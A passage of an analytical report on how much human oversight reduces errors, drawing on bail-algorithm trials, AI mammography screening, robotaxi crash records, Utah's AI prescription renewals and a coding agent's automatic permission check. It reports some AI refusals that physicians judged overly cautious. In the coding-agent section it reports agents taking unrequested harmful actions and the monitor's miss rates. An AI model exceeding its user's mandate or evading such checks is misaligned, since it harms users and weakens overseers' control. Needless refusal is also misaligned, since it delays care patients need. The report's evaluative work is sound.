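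Short experiments also do not show what the job does to people over months. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were volunteers in a workshop and did the task only once. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticizes research on oversight for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Someone who checks an AI's marks every day might become quicker at finding its typical mistakes, or might stop looking for them, and a single session cannot show which.

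## Trials in courts and hospitals

Field trials study oversight in real courts and hospitals, where errors occur at their natural rate, overseers have their usual workload, and wrong decisions have consequences. But unlike in the laboratory, researchers often cannot tell which decisions were right.

### Selective labels

If a judge sets bail that a defendant cannot afford and he waits in jail for his trial, nobody can learn whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can later observe.

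The problem makes strict judges look better than they are. A judge who detains everybody never releases a person who reoffends, so her record shows no mistakes. An algorithm that would have released some of those people is even harder to score, because nobody knows how they would have behaved.

### Randomising what the judge sees

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) offer a partial solution in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by comparing a judge working alone, a judge who sees an AI's recommendation, and the AI alone. Human oversight is retained in the second arm and removed in the third.

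They first define two kinds of error. In a wrongful release, the judge frees someone who then misses court or commits a new offence. In needless bail, the judge demands money from someone who, without it, would still have attended court and committed no new offence.

Software produces a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in randomly selected cases. Defendants do not know whether the judge has seen the recommendation, so it can affect their behaviour only by changing the judge's decision.

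Because defendants are assigned to the groups at random, about the same share of each group would behave well if released. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. In the first group, the judge sees no recommendations and releases 60 people who go on to behave well. In the second, the judge sees recommendations and releases 57 such people. If 75 people in each group would behave well, the judge imposes needless bail on 15 in the first group and 18 in the second. If the true number is 80, the figures are 20 and 23. The researchers don't know the true number, but the difference is 3 either way. They can count wrongful releases directly, so they can estimate the difference in total errors between the groups, subject only to ordinary sampling error.

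They cannot do this for the AI alone, because it did not decide any of the cases. Instead, they compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions:

- Where the AI and the judge agree, removing the judge changes nothing.
- Where the AI recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, his later behaviour shows which of them was right.
- Where the AI recommended release and the judge imposed bail, nobody can know. The researchers calculate the result once as if the AI were right in all these cases, and once as if it were wrong in all of them.

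The true difference must lie between these two results. They are close together if the judge seldom imposes bail against the AI's recommendation.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based mainly on a defendant's age and criminal history. A local formula turns the score into a recommendation for release or cash bail.

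| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score recommended bail, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
| Score recommended release, judge chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

Seeing the score moved the judge slightly towards its recommendations but did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. Wrongful releases, needless bail and total errors all stayed about the same.

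Decisions based on the score alone were worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen the score. Following the score alone would have led to needless bail for significantly more people, especially non-white defendants, while the difference in wrongful releases was generally not significant. When the researchers counted only new violent offences, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

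The table shows how the bounds work. About 5% of defendants went on to commit a new violent offence, so suppose that 8 of the 162 people whom the judge released against the recommendation did. Using the score alone would have led to 154 errors in those cases, compared with the judge's 8, so removing the judge adds 146 errors. In the 70 cases where the judge imposed bail against the recommendation, removing the judge could prevent up to 70 errors or add up to 70. The total is therefore between 76 and 216 more errors, or 8 to 23 per 100 cases. The upper figure assumes that all 70 defendants would have committed violent offences, which is very unlikely, so the true figure in this example is probably close to 76.

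But when the outcome is this rare, the method makes almost any harsh decision-maker look inaccurate. Releasing all 948 defendants would produce about 47 errors, whereas the judge who saw the score imposed bail on at least 196 people who would not have committed a violent offence, out of 243 in total. By this measure, releasing everyone would be better than following either the judge or the score. The result mainly shows that the score recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it.

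Whether that makes the score worse depends on how bad needless bail is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was preferable to the score alone if needless bail does at least 0.35 times as much harm as wrongly releasing someone who commits a violent offence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and they did not favour the score alone at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

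The researchers also gave the dozen facts behind each person's score to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. These results are weak evidence about how current models would perform, because current models are far more capable than a simple points score or an early language model and could read the police report as well.

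The full trial also found no benefit from showing judges the score. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that 28% of defendants committed new offences when the court had the score and 27% when it did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. They suggest this is likely because the score did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and because bail itself deterred few defendants. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released but not if they had to pay bail.

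That estimate affects the comparison with the score alone. If bail rarely prevents an offence, most offences that follow a wrongful release would have happened even with bail. Needless bail then matters more relative to wrongful release, which strengthens the case against replacing the judge with a harsher algorithm.

One weakness in the design is that the same judge decided cases with and without the score. A judge who learns something from the score in one case may apply it to a later case without the score, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to show how judges' biases can change the effect measured in a trial.

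### Judges who override the algorithm

A study of another American city seems to support the opposite conclusion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

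Ben-Michael and colleagues place this study, which was not a randomised trial, among those that rely on cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. The behaviour of people released by a lenient judge gives some idea of how those detained by a strict judge would have behaved if released. This comparison depends on the two judges receiving similar cases, which a randomised trial can ensure by design.

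The successful judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The review treats this explanation as suggestive. The study covered only 62 judges, about six of whom beat the algorithm.

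Both findings can be true. The algorithm in Dane County was poor at sorting people by risk, which left more errors for an overseer to correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues also studied decisions by only one judge, who may have resembled the successful minority. And they counted needless bail as an error, whereas Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among the people judges released. A judge who releases more low-risk people than the algorithm would may do well on the first measure but not the second.

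Judges who can override an algorithm can reduce errors overall even if most of them do worse than the algorithm. Suppose ten judges handle equal numbers of cases. Nine of them each add 5 errors by overriding the algorithm, and the tenth prevents 60. Ninety per cent of the judges do worse than the algorithm, but letting it decide every case would add 15 errors.

In that example, the best policy is to let only the tenth judge override the algorithm. A court that tried this would have to identify good judges from past cases and check that they still did well in later ones, because a judge who has made few overrides can have a good record by luck. It would also have to decide whether the kind of hearing defendants get should depend on which judge they are assigned.

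### The same score in Utah

Trials of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah show that results depend heavily on the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from documents without a hearing. Judges departed from the score's recommendation in about 58% of cases when they did not see the score and in about 52% when they did. They were much harsher than the judge in Dane County, who was usually more lenient than the score when the two disagreed. Without the score, the Utah judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 53% of all cases.

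The bounding method is almost useless in Utah because the outcome is unknown whenever a judge imposes bail on someone the score would have released. Without further information about each case, the bounds would be roughly 90 percentage points apart. Imai and colleagues assume that they observed everything that influenced the judges, including the police officer's written account of the arrest. They can then use similar defendants whom judges released to estimate how the others would have behaved. The assumption is plausible because there was no hearing, but the data cannot prove it.

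They also define a good decision in more detail. Some defendants would behave well or reoffend whether or not they were given bail. For others, bail prevents an offence or causes one. A score that predicts only what happens after release cannot distinguish people whom bail would deter from those it would not.

The best arrangement depends on how the court weighs the harms. The more bail harms defendants, the stronger the case for showing judges the score, because seeing it made judges in Utah more lenient. If courts set bail by the score alone, there would probably be far less bail in Utah and more in Dane County.

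### Breast screening in Sweden

Cancers that radiologists miss are easier to count than needless bail, because they usually cause symptoms or appear in a later test. Counting the cancers found between screening rounds, called interval cancers, takes years, but it gives researchers some of the ground truth that bail trials lack.

The largest trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard process with an AI-supported one in about 106,000 women, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

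The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read each mammogram with a low or intermediate score, and two read each one with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and radiologists' total reading work fell by 44%. The trial therefore removed the second human reader for most mammograms, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

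| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The increase in detection was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more).

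Gommers and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% more interval cancers for this trial, or about 35 extra per 100,000 women. The upper limit of 18% was just below that margin, so the process passed. Even a trial of this size could only narrowly rule out a 20% increase in a harm that affects fewer than 2 women in 1,000.

The share of cancers detected can rise because fewer women develop interval cancers, or because screening finds more cancers in total. The rates in the table imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. Even if interval cancers had not fallen at all, this increase would have raised the share detected from 73.8% to about 78.5%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness. The AI group had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, which is reassuring, but Gommers and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain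 the difference.

The trial is strong evidence that a radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists without it. It does not measure how much risk removing human oversight would add, because both groups had human readers. It also changed the number of readers and added AI at the same time, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Other programmes have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany, although neither programme assigned women to AI at random.

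### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes much closer to testing AI without human oversight. It included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the results, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in Nature Medicine.

The researchers put every mammogram through two processes. In the standard process, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. In the other, the AI scored them from 1 to 10, classified those scoring 1 to 7 as normal without human review, and sent the rest to two radiologists who had AI support. Because every mammogram went through both processes, no woman's screening depended on the AI alone.

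| | Standard process | AI process |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with no human reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI process found 15% more cancers with 64% less reading. But recalls rose by almost 15%, which exceeded the trial's limit of a 5% relative increase. More women without cancer had to come back for further tests.

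The rise in detection is the net result of a gain and a loss. Among the mammograms that radiologists still read in the AI process, they found 228 cancers with AI support, 41 more than the 187 found in the standard process. Radiologists in the AI process did not read the mammograms that the AI classified as low-risk, so it missed all 11 cancers that the standard process found in that group. If the hospital had kept both the AI support and the low-risk readings, it might have found 239 cancers.

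This is a good estimate of what the human readers contributed in the low-risk group, about one extra cancer found for every 1,800 women. Finding those 11 cancers took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. Radiologists might find more cancers by using that time on high-risk women, or by screening people who currently wait too long. Human readers would also have recalled some healthy women in the low-risk group, which counts against keeping those readings. A health service could reasonably keep or remove the readers, but it should not use the overall gain to claim that removing them had no downside.

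The readers in the standard process did not see the AI's score, so they were not strictly overseeing it. A radiologist who knew that the AI had classified a mammogram as low-risk might look less carefully and catch fewer than those 11 cancers. Among the mammograms that two radiologists read with AI support, the AI process also missed 13 cancers that the standard process found, so human readers did not prevent every miss.

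The trial also could not compare interval cancers, because each woman went through both processes. If the standard process found a woman's cancer, doctors treated it, so nobody could see what would have happened under the AI process alone. Selective labels therefore affect this trial too, though less severely than in bail cases.

A smaller study gives some idea of which cancers both processes might miss. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers, of which 19 had AI scores between 1 and 7. When radiologists reviewed the earlier images, they found no sign of cancer in 12 of the 19 cases. A human reader would probably have missed those too. The other seven had at least a slight sign, but the radiologists knew that cancer had developed, which makes faint signs much easier to see.

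### Language models and physician review

Reading a mammogram leads to one of two decisions, to recall the woman or not. A language model that gives medical advice can suggest many treatments, so it is harder to test in a trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, therefore separates image-based tasks from open-ended clinical reasoning. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in two image-based tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy.

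Chanda and colleagues' experiment on skin disease allowed the right comparison, but it used test questions instead of patients. A clinical trial of marginal risk would assign patients at random to receive the model's advice either directly or after a physician had reviewed it, then follow their health. An ethics committee might well refuse to allow the unreviewed group, at least for serious illnesses.

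A hospital could avoid this problem by having specialists compare the model's original advice with the physician's version without knowing which is which. An agency could do the same with files its overseers had changed. But the selective labels problem would arise again, because if a physician replaces one drug with another, the patient's recovery shows how the second drug worked but not how the first would have.

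### Other overseers, systems and places

A well-run trial can show that changing an arrangement caused a difference in decisions or outcomes. The result is for particular overseers using one version of a system in one place, and it could differ if any of these changed.

Judges respond to similar tools in different ways. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk score, describes research in Kentucky where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A reform meant to increase releases instead increased racial disparities. In Virginia, some judges followed the algorithm and others mostly ignored it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation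 has less to fear if the defendant reoffends. Removing the judges would have different effects in each of these courts, even with the same algorithm.

Results also vary between groups of patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports that an AI for mammography classified 64% of examinations as low-risk in a reference group, but only 52% in women who had had breast surgery. Radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 low-risk examinations in the reference group and 0.7 in the surgery group, but there were so few cancers that the true rate after surgery could have been as high as 4.1 per 1,000. A hospital with many patients who had had breast surgery would save less reading time than the main figures suggest, and would know less about the risk of skipping the low-risk readings.

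Ordinary technical faults can matter as much as the AI's accuracy. In a Scottish evaluation, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an old software error prevented the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. The AI did not read a further 1,260 examinations because they were of types it did not accept. Human readers still examined every mammogram. A clinic without radiologists would need a reliable way to notice the missing images and find somebody to read them.

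Trials are also slow compared with AI development. The Swedish results came out three years after the last woman joined, partly because interval cancers take time to appear. By then, a hospital may be buying a newer version of the software, which the trial did not test. The new version may well be better, but a change in how it assigns risk scores could alter which mammograms lose their human reader.

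An organisation can reduce these uncertainties by copying the Córdoba design before it removes any staff. The new system records what it would have decided while staff continue to handle every case, and the organisation then examines the disagreements. This tests the new system on local cases without exposing anyone to an unsupervised decision. A mammogram trial would show how many cancers the local radiologists find in the low-risk group. A bail court would still not know how the people it detained would have behaved if released, however long it ran the test.

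## Operating records after the human supervisor is withdrawn

Operating records are the crash reports, logs and complaints collected while a system is in ordinary use. They can cover millions of miles or commands, far more than any trial, and they are the only direct evidence of what happens after an overseer leaves. Tesla's robotaxis, an AI agent that writes software, and a prescription service in Utah all began with a person checking the system's work, and in each case the company then withdrew that person or planned to. But the companies did not withdraw overseers at random, so the periods with and without them also differ in other ways.

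### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car who could stop it. Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but in March Electrek (2026) reported that about 35 cars in Austin still had monitors and only one did not.

Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, so the crash counts come from Tesla's own filings. The mileage figures are less reliable. For the period with monitors, DSHR's Blog (2026) gives an estimate extrapolated from Tesla's earnings reports. The driverless figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company. The injury figures for the period with monitors come from CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in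 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

| | Monitor in the car | Nobody in the driver's or monitor's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Late January to September 2026 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Crashes that injured someone | 2 | At least 1 |
| Miles per crash | About 57,000 | About 83,000 |

The driverless cars crashed about 12 times per million miles, compared with 17.5 times for cars with monitors. That is almost a third less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the mileage figures are exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from a crash rate 65% lower to one 33% higher. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors, but the rate here leaves out five of them because there is no matching mileage.

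Monthly counts are even easier to misread, because the fleet was growing quickly. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead presents as a decline in safety. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla put its unsupervised total at just over 380,000 miles on 22 July. If both mileage figures are right, the cars had nine crashes in perhaps half a million miles by the end of July and 15 in about 1.5 million miles over the next two months, so crashes per mile fell.

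Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is no more reliable, because the driverless cars had already had several crashes by then. Some were plainly not the robotaxi's fault. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two in the filing for mid-June to mid-July in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. A monitor could hardly have prevented those, and counting them makes it harder to detect any effect monitors have on the crashes they could prevent.

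Tesla did not remove every human, as it still employs teleoperators, who can drive a car from a distance. Motorhead found five crashes in which a teleoperator was driving, three of them after 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the earliest crash, in which a monitor asked for help and the teleoperator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. A stopped car is often fairly safe, so an overseer who takes over and crashes it adds harm, much like a caseworker who overturns a correct decision.

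Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also has remote staff, but they advise the car while its software continues to drive. Among more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and its competitor Zoox have filed since 2021, Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving. "Driverless" therefore covers different amounts of human oversight, and a comparison between companies should state what the remote staff can do.

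### Why before-and-after records mislead

Companies tend to withdraw supervisors once the system has improved. Suppose an early version of a robotaxi's software would crash 30 times per million miles by itself, and monitors prevent half of those crashes, leaving 15. The company improves the software until it would crash only 12 times by itself, then removes the monitors. This doubles the crash rate, because monitors would have cut the new version's crashes to six. But because the software also improved, the company's records show crashes falling from 15 per million miles to 12, and removing the monitors seems to have made the cars safer.

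Companies also start in the easiest places. Electrek reported that Tesla's first unsupervised car stayed within a small part of the Austin service area. Location can matter considerably. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. A company that removed its drivers in Phoenix and kept them elsewhere would appear to have gained from removing them.

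The early record of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, shows how comparing injury counts with and without a human driver can mislead. The car had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, while both crashes that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, as Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports. Tesla probably puts a driver in the car for its riskiest driving, so the injury counts alone don't show that human drivers make the Cybercab more dangerous.

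Robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention to anyone, so DSHR's Blog's figure that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crash nearly four times as often as a normal driver may be too high. Tesla used to ask NHTSA to redact parts of its robotaxi reports, and in two of the five teleoperator crashes it did not list a remote operator in the driver field. For private Teslas with driver assistance, the most serious crashes are the most likely to be missing from the records because, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office, the company's automatic reporting system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment.

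Some harms involve no crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began examining a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars have put children at risk without adding to the crash count.

A company could avoid the first two biases by assigning monitors to cars at random. Tesla had cars with and without monitors in Austin at the same time, but it does not seem to have compared them in this way.

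### Replaying the interventions of safety drivers

The best-known figures about Waymo compare the AI driving alone with people driving alone. The company claims over 90% fewer collisions than human drivers (Yarin and Anand, 2026, *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*). This comparison is useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it does not show what happened when the safety drivers left.

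To estimate what safety drivers contribute, engineers have to work out what would have happened without them. Electrek pointed out that Tesla's monitors presumably prevented crashes that never appeared in the data. One way to count these crashes is to replay each intervention in simulation. The car records what its sensors detected and when the driver took over. Engineers reconstruct the scene, remove the driver's action, and let the software continue from that moment while simulated road users react to it. If the simulated car hits something, the driver probably prevented a collision.

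Waymo's early report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), covers 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and simulating what would have happened if the operators had not intervened produced 29 more. By this estimate, the cars would have had about 47 contacts without operators, or 7.7 per million miles instead of 3.0, so operators prevented 62% of them. None of the 47 would have been expected to cause severe injury.

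These numbers describe software from 2019, and today's operators would probably have far fewer contacts to prevent. The method is still one of the few ways to estimate marginal risk from a record in which the overseer was always present. It works like checking only the files that a caseworker changed, except that a simulation replaces the assessor.

The estimate depends on how the simulated road users behave. If ten of the 29 other drivers would in reality have braked in time, the total falls from 47 to 37. If the simulation assumes quicker reactions than real drivers have, it misses collisions. The replayed software must also behave as it would have on the road, and the log must include every intervention that mattered. Engineers should replay the actual crashes too, because a driver may have caused some of them by taking over. A company can repeat the simulations with slower and faster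 reactions and publish the range of results to show how much its assumptions matter.

Finding out what a refused action would have done is easier for some systems than for others. If a user refuses an AI agent's command, engineers can run it in a copy of the computer system and see what damage it does. A patient cannot be copied, so they cannot run the same kind of test when a physician refuses to renew a prescription.

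### Coding agents that stop asking for approval

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an AI-based check reviews potentially risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic thus replaced users' approval of individual actions with an automatic check, but users can still watch the agent and stop it.

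Users had been approving 97% of requests. An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem that users weren't reading the requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of all commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which is more revealing. People evidently object much more often when asked about the direction of the work than when asked about one command among hundreds.

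Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was measuring whether they caught it. The company then gave the same commands to the automatic check. The full results can be calculated from the totals it published.

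| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the laboratory finding that people miss more errors when errors are rare.

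The check missed 116 commands, and testers refused six of those. Requiring human approval as well as the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and the share caught by about half a percentage point. This is good evidence that routine approval of single commands adds very little once a decent check is in place. The evidence would be stronger if the testers had had something to lose, but they were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs. A developer looking after a company's only customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

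In the earlier account, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, and the agent usually only had to try again. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

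Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 3 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 10 in every 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would have occurred in 19 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the result. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or doing safer work.

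The agent also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A lower rate of harm per command could therefore come with more harm per session or per week. Anthropic both collected these figures and sells the product, but it could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing the number of sessions and commands in each mode.

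### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Doctronic, a health technology company, began using an AI system to renew prescriptions for people in Utah, at $4 each. The state granted a 12-month waiver of some of its rules on who may prescribe. The system can renew about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but cannot start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs.

The plan was to withdraw physicians in stages, but published accounts of the stages differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 patients. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, adds that they would do so before the prescription went out, and would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the same numbers to requests within each group of medicines.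 This difference matters because 250 patients spread over all 190 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase involves checking only 10% of cases.

Once the reviews end, the system is supposed to pass difficult cases to a clinician, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians. But the reviews have lasted longer than one would expect from the numbers. About three months after the launch, a clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.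 Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase after seven months. These results therefore come from renewals that doctors reviewed, and cannot show what happens to patients without that review.

The records give some idea of what the physicians contributed. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, so the second physician agreed with the AI on six of every nine cases the first had questioned. If the second physicians were right, most of the questions only delayed the renewal.

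That leaves about three in 100 that neither physician accepted. By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests, of which the AI had completed fewer than 600. In 13 reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic, which relays these figures from a local investigation, does not give the number of renewals reviewed. The 13 would be about 2.2% of the total if 600 were reviewed, or about 0.6% if all 2,317 were. Without physicians, those renewals would go out wrongly unless a pharmacist stopped them.

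According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the state medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's judgment, but the physicians were reviewing information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests to be used safely. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can see laboratory results. If a worrying test result is missing from the file, the AI and both physicians can all agree and be wrong. A patient's own doctor, who provided the oversight before the pilot, might have known about the result.

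The count of harms has a similar gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report complaints and any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". After three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. But a patient whose heart condition slowly worsens may never connect it with a renewal, and would then have no reason to tell Doctronic.

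Wrongful refusals also matter. When the AI declined to renew a prescription and passed the case on, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. Without the physicians, some of those patients would have waited longer for medicine they needed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the agreement rates from the first phase would no longer apply to the system in use, so the company should repeat the review before it withdraws the physicians.

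Most of the data so far comes from Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state has since started an outside review with ten volunteer clinicians and removed one drug from the list.

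### The rule of three

Suppose physicians review the first 250 renewals and find no serious harm. There is a simple way to work out how much this proves. If each renewal has a probability p of causing harm, and the renewals are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

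(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the auditor's sample size of 3/q cases. After 250 clean renewals, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,250 clean renewals, which is the total for the first two phases in most accounts, it could be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year at that rate would seriously harm 240 people. Tesla's 380,000 miles with no "notable" incidents are compatible with a rate as high as one such incident every 127,000 miles.

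To show with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in a million actions, an organisation needs a record of about three million actions without that harm. If the harm occurs once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million actions, because the upper bound on the rate is then 4.7/n, where n is the number of actions.

A popular coding agent could run three million commands quickly, but someone has to check that none of them caused harm. Users will notice a deleted database but may never notice a password that the agent copied to the wrong place. If only half of all harms are detected, the agent needs six million commands with no detected harm. The rule of three also assumes that the actions resemble future ones and are independent of one another, but near-identical commands from one company are not independent. For catastrophic harm by AI agents, a long enough record would take too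 long to collect.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

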